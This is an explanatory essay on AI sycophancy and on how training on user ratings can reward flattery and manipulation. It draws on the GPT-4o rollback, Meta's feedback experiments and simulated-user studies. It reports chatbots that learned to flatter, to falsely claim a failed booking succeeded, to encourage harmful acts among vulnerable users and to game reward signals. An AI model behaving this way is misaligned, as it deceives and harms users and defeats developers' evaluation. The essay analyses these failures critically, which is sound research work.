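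The style of flattery seems to matter too. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people trusted a chatbot more when they found it excited and less when they found it obsequious, but their trust was almost uncorrelated with uncritical agreement. If that holds more widely, users may rate an updated chatbot lower if it grovels, but not if it agrees with false claims.

Together, these results suggest that users approve more of an agreeable chatbot than of a blunt one, but that making an already agreeable chatbot more agreeable raises approval little and may slightly lower it. If so, the effect of an update on ratings depends on how flattering the chatbot already was. A company that makes its model less sycophantic will probably lose some approval even if the answers improve.

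### The candidate that won the A/B test

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a company releasing a flattering model after a favourable test. OpenAI published two posts about it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated it for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

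Engineers built many versions of the update with slightly different training recipes. They picked the few that scored best on intelligence and safety and A/B tested them on some users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. How often users returned had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

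HH also did well in offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour. But OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. Its researchers were working on related problems, such as models that mirror users and users who rely on them emotionally, but that work was not yet part of the pre-launch checks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

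The remaining check was hands-on testing, which OpenAI calls a vibe check. OpenAI wrote that this testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off and some were more concerned about its tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account differs. According to them, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI's own staff had identified the fault before the launch.

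### The argument for launching

OpenAI described the choice as whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". Its reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. Users in the A/B test liked the new model.
2. What users like is a fair measure of what helps them.
3. The testers' doubts were subjective.
4. So OpenAI should launch the model.

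Users probably did like the updated model. OpenAI says its test "seemed to indicate" this, and the employees' account of user preferences and daily return is consistent with it. This doesn't show that users liked the flattery. The update also aimed to improve other things, such as science, coding and memory, and these improvements could have raised approval even if the flattery added nothing.

The second premise failed, and OpenAI had reasons to doubt it at the time. Most of the experiments described above came later, but Sharma and colleagues had shown in 2023 that human judges tend to favour answers that match a user's beliefs. OpenAI had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o. It had also published a rule that its models should avoid sycophancy, which makes sense only if users sometimes like answers that are bad for them.

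OpenAI also received a warning from users in the form of praise. In March 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Those users would presumably have given the same conversations a thumbs up if they had rated them.

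Whether people returned each day was also a doubtful measure. In a month-long study of 981 people, which OpenAI began with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in autumn 2024, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Their problems may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it, but in either case frequent use did not reliably show that the chatbot was helping.

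The third premise was true, but it is a weak reason to ignore the doubts. What matters is how much more likely each piece of evidence would be if the model were sycophantic than if it were sound. Suppose OpenAI had initially put the chance of serious sycophancy at 20%, and that a sycophantic model and a sound one were each 80% likely to win the A/B test. The win would then leave the chance at 20%, because it was equally likely either way. Now suppose experienced testers say that something feels off about 60% of sycophantic models but only 15% of sound ones. Their doubts raise the chance to:

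(0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 50%

These numbers are invented. If testers disliked every change of tone, their doubts would be much weaker evidence, and a company could check for this by reviewing their verdicts on earlier updates. But a subjective judgement can be more informative than a precise measurement that would come out the same whether or not the fault is present. The good offline results were similarly uninformative because none of those evaluations tested for sycophancy.

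OpenAI could also have measured the behavior the testers suspected, using tests that Sharma and colleagues had published along with their data. In one test, a model comments on the same poem or argument twice, and the user says in only one of the requests that they wrote it or like it. If the comments are kinder in that case, the model is responding to the user and not to the text. In another test, the user replies to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" An early Claude model wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Running such tests on both the old version and HH would have delayed the launch but shown whether the testers were right.

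Willison wrote that OpenAI's biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. OpenAI largely agreed, writing that launching was "the wrong call" and that the company was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly.

### From release to rollback

The update was the default for ChatGPT's users for only a few days.

- On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began the rollout. It had expected a fairly subtle change and did not announce it in advance.
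- On Friday 25 April it completed the rollout. Altman wrote on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality".
- Over the weekend, users complained that ChatGPT was praising them absurdly. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential".
- On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI decided to withdraw the update and changed the system prompt as a stopgap.
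- On Monday 28 April it started the rollback, and staff gathered in an improvised war room to work out what had gone wrong.
- On Friday 2 May it published its longer explanation.

The people in the A/B test had liked HH, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. These reactions are compatible because people who post complaints are a small, self-selected group, and many of the others may have been content. Opinion remained divided long afterwards. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy and found serious concern in about 9.5% of them and positive feelings in about 10%.

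Public release also let users see each other's answers. A person in an A/B test who is told that their business plan is brilliant may believe it, but someone who has seen the same praise for soggy cereal has a reason to doubt it. OpenAI's two posts give no figures for thumbs ratings after the release, so it isn't clear whether these ratings ever fell.

The rollback removed only the latest increase in flattery. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which it described as more balanced. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. If GG was also the control in the A/B test, which seems likely because it was the current version, then the test compared HH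 with a model that already flattered users too much, and could at most show how much worse HH was than GG.

### What caused the flattery

OpenAI's explanation is more tentative than many retellings of it. Its "early assessment" was that changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data may together have made the model more sycophantic. The additional reward signal based on thumbs ratings was only one of these changes. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

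Adding a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can favor flattery even if nobody intends it to. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the ratings signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.74 overall and the flattering one 0.66. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores 0.75 and the honest one 0.65. OpenAI has not published the weights it used.

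It is also unclear how new OpenAI's use of thumbs ratings was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using them in this way for the first time, since it had collected them for years. But in its first post, OpenAI described thumbs feedback as part of how it normally shapes its models, and said that in this update it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The additional reward may have been a new way of using data that already played some part in training.

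Hill and Valentino-DeVries state the cause more firmly. They report that teams examining HH identified "the culprit" as training that gave too much weight to the exchanges users liked. This supports OpenAI's suspicion about user feedback, but the article doesn't describe the teams' analysis. To measure how much the thumbs reward contributed, OpenAI would have to train the update with and without it and test both versions for sycophancy. Neither of its posts reports such a comparison.

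Later research gives another reason not to blame users' preferences for all of a model's sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. Before preference training began, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

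That study concerns much smaller models and doesn't use ratings from live users. A tendency from early training also can't explain why one version of GPT-4o was noticeably more flattering than the version before it. But the study does suggest that the model would still have been somewhat sycophantic without the thumbs reward, as the trouble with GG also indicates. A separate problem is that thumbs may no longer be a useful check on a model trained to get good ratings.

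### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over behaviour such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, improve its A/B tests, and announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It was considering an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested users would try some models before launch. Its first post also described plans to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback, and to let users choose between several personalities.

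OpenAI's technical documentation for GPT-5, released in August 2025, is good evidence that the company began measuring sycophancy. In it, OpenAI listed less sycophancy among the model's main advances. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. OpenAI also looked for sycophantic answers in early A/B tests, where they became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The A/B measurement is more relevant to the April failure, because OpenAI's A/B test at that time had no measure that could distinguish a better answer from a more flattering one.

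The company also became more open about small changes. When some users found GPT-5 too formal, OpenAI announced that it was making the model warmer, with touches such as "Good question" but "not flattery". In a forum thread, *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a user quoted the announcement, including its statement that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, and complained that "Great question!" was now appearing where it had not before. The announcement gave no figures for the tests, so outsiders could not tell how large an increase they would have detected.

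OpenAI published more detail for its 3 October 2025 update to the default model. It compared the new version with the one from 15 August on several safety evaluations, including some it had created for that release. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations. By late November 2025, users could choose between personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly".

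The promise to block launches on qualitative evidence is harder to verify from outside, because an update that OpenAI held back after testers disliked it would normally not appear in the release notes. The commercial pressure that had favoured HH continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. According to four employees, his message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

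## Why a signal used in training stops being an independent check

OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on thumbs ratings and then used thumbs ratings to help judge the result. When a company does this, the ratings are no longer an independent check on the model, even if its users are sincere and its A/B test is well run.

Ratings track quality imperfectly because users also reward other things. Training a model to get higher ratings favors whatever changes raise them most easily. Some of those changes improve the answers, while others raise ratings without improving the answers. A rise in ratings after such training is therefore weak evidence that the answers got better, since the ratings would probably have risen either way. The model may well have improved, but the company needs other evidence to confirm it.

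### How approval can rise while accuracy falls

In a hypothetical example, users approve of 85% of a chatbot's correct answers, 80% of wrong answers that agree with them and 30% of wrong answers that are blunt. The company trains the model to get more approval.

| | Correct | Wrong but agreeable | Wrong and blunt | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 5% | 15% | 76.5% |
| After training | 76% | 22% | 2% | 82.8% |

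Approval rises by 6.3 points while accuracy falls by 4. Correcting a blunt wrong answer raises its chance of approval by 55 points, but making it agreeable and leaving it wrong raises it by 50. Agreeableness is also easier to learn, because the same habit works on every subject, while each correction may require knowledge the model lacks. The habit makes some correct answers wrong, but this lowers the chance of approval by only 5 points for each one.

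Someone who saw only the 82.8% approval figure could badly misjudge the new model. That figure would have meant about 95% accuracy if training had made the model more accurate without changing how often its wrong answers were agreeable.

Individual ratings also become less informative. Before training, 89% of approved answers were correct, compared with 51% of the others. After training, the figures were 78% and 66%, so a reviewer who uses disapproval to find wrong answers will find fewer of them.

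The result depends on how often users approve of agreeable mistakes. If they approved of only 40%, the same change in the model would lower overall approval from 74.5% to 74.0%, and training on approval would not favour it.

### Goodhart's law

This is a case of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them to control the economy. The popular version is that a measure becomes unreliable once people make it a target.

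*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the law. In the regressional form, the measure contains random error, so the highest-scoring options got their scores partly by luck and are less good than they look. In the extremal form, optimisation reaches unusual cases where the measure no longer matches the goal. In the causal form, somebody changes the measure without affecting the goal, like a teacher who alters pupils' grades. In the adversarial form, other people or systems respond to the measure in ways that undermine it.

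The worked example best fits a type of adversarial Goodhart called the cobra effect. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people started breeding cobras to collect the money. The authorities had overlooked this way of producing dead cobras. In the worked example, agreeableness is the overlooked way of producing approval. "Adversarial" is slightly misleading here, because the chatbot needs no aims of its own. Training only has to reinforce whatever users approve of.

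Regressional error alone would be much less serious, because the answers would still be better on average, even though the rise in approval would overstate the improvement. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. If large errors are common enough, the highest-scoring answers may be mostly ones the measure badly overrates.

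*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one is safe. Errors in the score cause trouble when they favour the behaviour that training selects.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a small example to show how a useful score can become harmful. A model gives one of three answers to a question, and the score depends partly on how acceptable the answer really is and partly on an irrelevant feature.

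| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score correctly puts A above B, and C is too rare to matter much. Suppose the model writes several answers and a program keeps the highest-scoring one. With these figures, average acceptability is 0.74 for a single answer and 0.84 for the best of four, because the program usually picks an A over a B. For the best of 100 it falls to 0.47, because there is usually at least one C, which gets the highest score. The average score rises throughout, from 0.55 to 0.61 to 0.64.

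This pattern, in which the score keeps rising after quality starts to fall, is called overoptimisation. A company could correctly find that using the score to pick the best of four answers improved quality, and then be badly wrong to trust the score to pick the best of 100.

### Training on love reactions

Meta trained models on user feedback and tested the effects on live users of Meta AI, its general-purpose chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that users could press and hold an answer to react with a heart, and did so for about 0.1% of answers.

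Meta preferred these "love reactions" to thumbs because they were more closely linked to whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. When the share of love reactions on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up. But people who already like a chatbot may both react warmly and come back, so the link doesn't show that earning more love reactions would make anyone stay.

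Meta trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict whether an answer would get a love reaction (a heart). Given two answers, only one of which had received a love reaction, it scored the one with the love reaction higher about 85% of the time. For ten earlier chatbot models, the reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in love reactions in A/B tests. The paper recommends using the score, along with other checks, to block bad releases.

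That correlation is impressive, but Meta had not directly trained any of the ten models to get hearts, so it provides little evidence about how reliable the score is once models are trained to raise it. The correlation also measures how well the score predicts hearts, and the responses that get the most hearts can differ from the best ones.

Meta then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to the love reward. It randomly assigned each user to one version and collected at least a million prompts per version. The helpfulness and safety figures in the table come from separate offline tests.

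| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the love reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise, from about 1,000 hearts per million answers to 1,280, is far too large to be chance. The 9.7% rise is less certain, because Meta's calculation treats every prompt as independent although many came from the same people. If this raised the variance by only 20% (a design effect of 1.2), the rise would no longer be statistically significant.

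The goodbyes are one example of training exploiting the signal. Users often gave a heart as they finished a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. After training, the model sometimes tried to end conversations that users had not finished. It replied to one greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

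But the goodbyes can explain only a small part of the rise in hearts. If messages containing "bye" still got hearts at twice the usual rate, the extra goodbyes would have increased hearts by about 2%. More of the increase probably came from the model's more cheerful tone, since the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Some users may have liked the cheerfulness, but the extra hearts are not evidence that the answers became more accurate, because the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones.

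The fall in helpfulness is better evidence about quality. That score comes from a reward model trained on expert annotators' choices, and it fell even though Meta was also training all three versions to raise it, so the fall is hard to dismiss. Its size is harder to interpret. The scale has no natural zero, so a score 16% lower doesn't mean the answers were 16% less helpful.

### The failure of version 12

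Meta had a clearer failure with the chatbots that play user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 successive versions of the underlying model, eight of which came after the public launch in July 2024. Meta aimed to increase engagement, and measured its breadth and depth in seven-day A/B tests against the existing version. Breadth is the average share of the test's time periods in which a user was active, and depth is the average amount of activity among those who used the product at all.

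Meta couldn't train on engagement directly, so it used reward models as substitutes. The main one learned from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two answers. Meta also trained models to predict five user signals: whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart, a thumbs up or a thumbs down, or write feedback on the answer. It ended up using only the continuation and thumbs-up predictions.

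Before each release, Meta calculated a win rate, the percentage of prompts where a reward model preferred the new version's answer to the old version's. It did this for conversations with the public and for internal conversations with contractors, researchers and content specialists. The table shows these win rates and the changes in engagement for the eight versions.

| Version | Win rate, public | Win rate, internal | Breadth | Depth |
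|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on public conversations and the worst result for depth. *CharacterFlywheel* attributes this to training that pushed the model towards kinds of answers on which the reward model was unreliable, a failure known as extremal Goodhart.

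The reward models' lower accuracy on new data makes this explanation plausible. A model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of that month's comparisons but only 57.2% of the next batch, from October. Random guessing would have given 50%.

Meta also had a second reward model that compared two answers directly instead of scoring each one separately. Its win rate for version 12 was 66.8%, which was misleading in the same way. The two models differed in design but were trained on the same annotators' choices. Predicted thumbs up and continuation didn't reveal the problem either, as both trended upwards from version 7 to version 12 in a small study.

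The 70.7% figure comes from a model of annotators' preferences, so version 12 is not a direct example of training on thumbs ratings. It shows that a reward model of any kind can become unreliable when a chatbot is trained to maximise its scores.

The evidence that version 12 was worse than its predecessor is weak. The 95% confidence interval for depth ran from −5.6% to −0.2%, barely excluding zero, and this was one of 16 engagement results. There is stronger evidence that the reward model was wrong, because its most favourable assessment came before a release with no measurable benefit.

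Meta now aims for win rates of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a danger sign. The table gives this rule little support, since versions 11 and 14 both exceeded 65% on public conversations and were among the most successful. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes version 12 more clearly, at 27 points compared with no more than 11 for any other version. However, either rule would rest on a single failure, which is weak evidence.

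### Why Meta stopped short of training directly on user signals

*CharacterFlywheel* concludes that models of user signals are unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, because they contain four biases that training could exploit.

Users often give no thumbs up to a clarifying question but give one to the concrete answer that follows. Because of this delay, the reward model learns to score long answers above clarifying questions, even when a good answer would have been impossible without the question.

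Ending bias arises because users tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when thanks, compliments and good wishes are common. A reward model trained on these ratings can learn to score such pleasantries highly even when they aren't what satisfied the user. Meta links this bias to ChatGPT's sycophancy, and it would also explain the needless goodbyes in the love-reaction experiment.

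Ratings also vary by activity. The ratio of positive to negative signals was very different for romantic role-play than for image generation, for example, so a reward model could predict ratings partly by recognising the activity. It might then do well on a test that mixed many kinds of conversation but still fail to pick the better of two replies to the same message.

Finally, the reward models relied too much on earlier parts of the conversation. Someone who has been cheerful for ten messages will probably approve of the next answer even if it is mediocre, so the reward model can predict approval from the user's mood without evaluating the answer.

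Correcting a reward model doesn't always remove the unwanted behaviour. In another experiment, Meta deleted all emojis from the reward model's input so that the model could not reward them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages.

Meta kept the user-signal models in a more limited role, helping to rank candidate answers from which it selected examples for the next version to imitate. This optimizes for the signal less strongly than reinforcement learning does, because the ranking can only choose among answers that existing models have written.

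### Learning to exploit vulnerable users

Experiments with simulated users had already suggested that training on feedback could lead to worse behavior than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used one language model to simulate users and rate another model's answers. They trained the second model on the most positive and most negative ratings, collected new ratings of its answers and repeated the process.

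In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip for the user, but the booking system returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to react badly when told about it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or commit violence, and gave good ratings if it encouraged them, so it learned to encourage them.

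Few real users would reward such encouragement, so the researchers reduced the share who did to 2%. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from background information and encouraged them, but still gave the other 98% appropriate advice.

Average ratings would hardly reveal this. If approval among the vulnerable 2% rose from 40% to 90%, overall approval would rise by one point, which a company would probably welcome. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal it either, since the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as before training.

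Two attempted remedies caused further problems. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved the model's results on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up to 75% of the data. The researchers also used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about success, but it learned to talk users out of making the trip, which the filter often missed. Because the filter was part of the training process, training reinforced the harmful behaviour that it failed to detect.

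Williams and colleagues built the users' weaknesses into the simulation, so their results show what training can do with exploitable feedback but don't measure how common such feedback is. They also used models that are small by current standards. Still, they identify a risk that is greater with users than with paid annotators, because users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, while a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer.

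### Ratings from real people

One objection is that live ratings come from real people, who are harder to fool than a reward model. Jackson and colleagues make this argument for Composer, a coding agent that Cursor trains on users' responses and can update as often as every five hours. They argue that a model that cheats in a simulated test gets a higher score, but programmers trying to finish their work will notice that the code doesn't run.

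The objection is right about errors in the reward model. Version 12 scored well on Meta's reward models, but live users did not respond as the models had predicted. Live ratings can expose the same kind of error in a reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Companies can also use fresh ratings to correct the reward model, though the correction may not last. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining on new human feedback slows overoptimisation but brings smaller gains each time. In an experiment in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a reward model learned to predict the scores of a more expert model. Each update realigned its predictions with the expert's scores, but further training against it led to overoptimisation within 200 steps every time. A reward model that also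 learned from the expert's written comments was more resistant to overoptimisation.

However, live ratings can't correct users' own errors. Real people give every approval in the worked example, including those for agreeable mistakes, and real people gave Meta's chatbot the extra hearts. Jackson and colleagues write that raising the reward must lead to a better model if the reward "truly captures what users want". That condition fails whenever users approve of an answer because they don't know what is wrong with it.

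Even when users notice a fault, their reaction may not reach the training signal. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer sent an invalid command to one of its tools, such as the one that reads files. Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because it was never penalized for them. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as negative examples.

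Thumbs ratings remain useful for detecting faults that the model could not have learned to hide in training. A server failure, or a routing error like the one that degraded some of Anthropic's answers in August 2025, arises after training and is unrelated to what users were rewarding. A pleasant tone does little to make up for an answer that never arrives. Ratings can therefore help detect faults in the machines that run a model, even when they are a poor measure of a newly trained model's quality. The company needs to set a new baseline after each trained release, though, because a more agreeable model will start with a higher approval rate.

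A drop in approval is also more informative than a rise. Training on approval should raise it whether or not the answers improve, so a drop probably means something has gone wrong.

### Degrees of independence

A check is independent to the extent that it doesn't share the errors training may have exploited. The table compares four checks on a model trained on thumbs ratings, from least to most independent.

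| Check | What it can reveal | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs ratings from live users | Outages and errors in the reward model | Pleasing answers that are wrong |
| Another signal from the same users, such as return visits | Tricks that work only on thumbs | Flattery that users enjoy and mistakes that they don't notice |
| Different judges, such as subject experts | Mistakes that users approved of | Faults that the experts also like or overlook |
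| Outcomes in the world, such as whether a booking exists | Failures that nobody could see in the conversation | Harms that the chosen outcome doesn't cover |

In the worked example, experts who checked the facts would find that accuracy had fallen from 80% to 76%. But using different judges doesn't guarantee an independent check. Sharma and colleagues found that crowdworkers also tended to favour answers that matched the user's beliefs. If a company has already trained the model on its annotators' preferences and asks the same annotators to evaluate the result, it is again judging the model by the preferences it was trained to satisfy.

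Outcomes depend much less on users' taste than ratings do. Checking an airline's records would immediately reveal that a chatbot had lied about booking a flight, even if the passenger was satisfied. The same check would miss a chatbot that talked people out of travelling, because it never claimed to have booked anything.

A check can also lose its independence without any training, when a company uses it to choose between prompts or versions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a case where a new prompt raised a score for "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0%. The prompt made the answers mimic the expected wording, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

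This pressure applies to Meta's engagement measures too. Engagement was the goal of the whole programme, but the measures still showed that version 12 had failed to hold users' attention, because training had raised the reward models' scores instead of engagement itself. But Meta also used engagement to choose between training methods. For example, it switched to a different form of reinforcement learning after the new method increased breadth by 1.5% in an A/B test. Repeated choices of this kind favour whatever keeps people using the product. The 19.4% gain in depth for version 13 would look the same whether the characters had become better company or users had found it harder to stop talking to them.

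## Satisfaction now and harm later

A company can miss a harm if it collects user feedback too early or from the wrong people. A delayed harm appears after the user has rated the answer. A diffuse harm affects many people or conversations slightly, or falls on people who never rate the chatbot. Four hypothetical cases show how these problems differ.

| What the chatbot does | The user's view when rating | What happens later | Who is harmed |
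|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a changing mole is nothing to worry about | Relieved | A doctor finds skin cancer months late | The user |
| Helps with every small decision | Each answer was useful | The user struggles to decide anything alone | The user |
| Drafts a furious message to the user's sister | Feels vindicated | The sister stops speaking to the user | The sister and the user |
| Writes payroll code that mishandles leap years | The code passes its tests | Salaries are wrong on 29 February | Colleagues |

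The bad advice about the mole does delayed harm, but the harm falls on one user, who eventually learns that the answer was wrong. The company could find out by asking that user again a year later, though by then it will probably have replaced the model several times.

The sister may be hurt within the hour, but she can't rate the chatbot's reply, and waiting longer for the sender's rating doesn't capture her view. The other people in the conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied couldn't rate the replies either.

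Dependence is hard for users to rate at any time, because every answer may be correct and the harm comes from the habit of relying on the chatbot. The harm from the payroll code is both delayed and diffuse. Until the code fails, it counts as a success under a measure such as Cursor's keep rate, and the colleague who repairs it may not know that a chatbot wrote it.

### How users rated conversations that could mislead them

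The Claude ratings study, *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some, Claude agreed that the user was the target of a surveillance plot. In others, it called a user's partner "toxic" or wrote romantic messages that the user seemed to send word for word. A language model sorted more than 500,000 rated interactions by how serious the risk of distortion was.

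Interactions with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions had a higher share of thumbs up than the average for all rated interactions. This held for each of the three types. The study then looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. The share of thumbs up was still above average where users had adopted false beliefs, but substantially below average where their value judgements or actions had been distorted.

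The difference probably arises because people who hold a false belief don't know it is false, while people who have sent a message they dislike often realize that they dislike it. Some users wrote that they had regretted it instantly, or "it wasn't me". But the study could count these cases only if the user came back to the conversation and said so. Someone who gave a thumbs up, sent the message, regretted it and never returned would still appear satisfied. The true rate of positive ratings among people who later had regrets is therefore probably higher than the study could measure.

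These findings don't establish that users prefer to be misled. The ratings applied to whole conversations, so a user may have been approving of something else in the same chat. The study also had no counterfactual, so we don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who go to a chatbot for reassurance may rate it highly whatever it tells them. However, the pattern held within each subject area, so a tendency to rate personal conversations more kindly than technical ones doesn't fully explain it.

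The people giving ratings may also have changed. The share of rated interactions with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest subjects. Claude may have become more willing to validate users, or users more willing to confide in it. Better models may also have given people fewer ordinary failures to complain about, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the ratings.

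The safest conclusion is that users don't reliably mark such conversations down. A preference model that Anthropic trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness gave a similar result. When the researchers used it to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts, the share of answers that could distort a user's judgement changed little.

Visible harm was also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations from December 2025, 0.048% showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% showed signs of a distorted action. These figures are probably underestimates, but harms this rare would hardly affect ratings even if users did object. Suppose an update causes another 0.05% of conversations to end in a false belief, and all of these users give a thumbs down, when 80% would otherwise have given a thumbs up. The share of positive ratings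 would fall by 0.04 percentage points, and detecting that drop would take about 16 million ratings of each version.

### A month with ChatGPT

To study delayed harm directly, researchers have to follow the same people over time. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes two such studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab.

The first study used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. Among about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode, most rarely or never triggered a typical classifier. In the top tenth, a few people triggered it in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide this group. The researchers also followed heavy users over time and found a small number whose conversations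 became more emotional, but they couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in the users' lives had caused the change.

The second was the randomised trial in which the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst outcomes. Researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that interferes with a person's life.

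The first analysis, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), linked heavier daily use to worse outcomes on all four measures. After adjusting for each person's starting level, the regression coefficients for daily use were 0.03 for loneliness, −0.05 for contact with people, 0.10 for dependence and 0.04 for problematic use. Loneliness at the start predicted loneliness at the end much more strongly, with a coefficient of 0.88.

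These figures don't show that heavy use caused the harm, because people chose how much to use the chatbot. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so the slight fall in average loneliness over the month could have come from the holidays or from ChatGPT.

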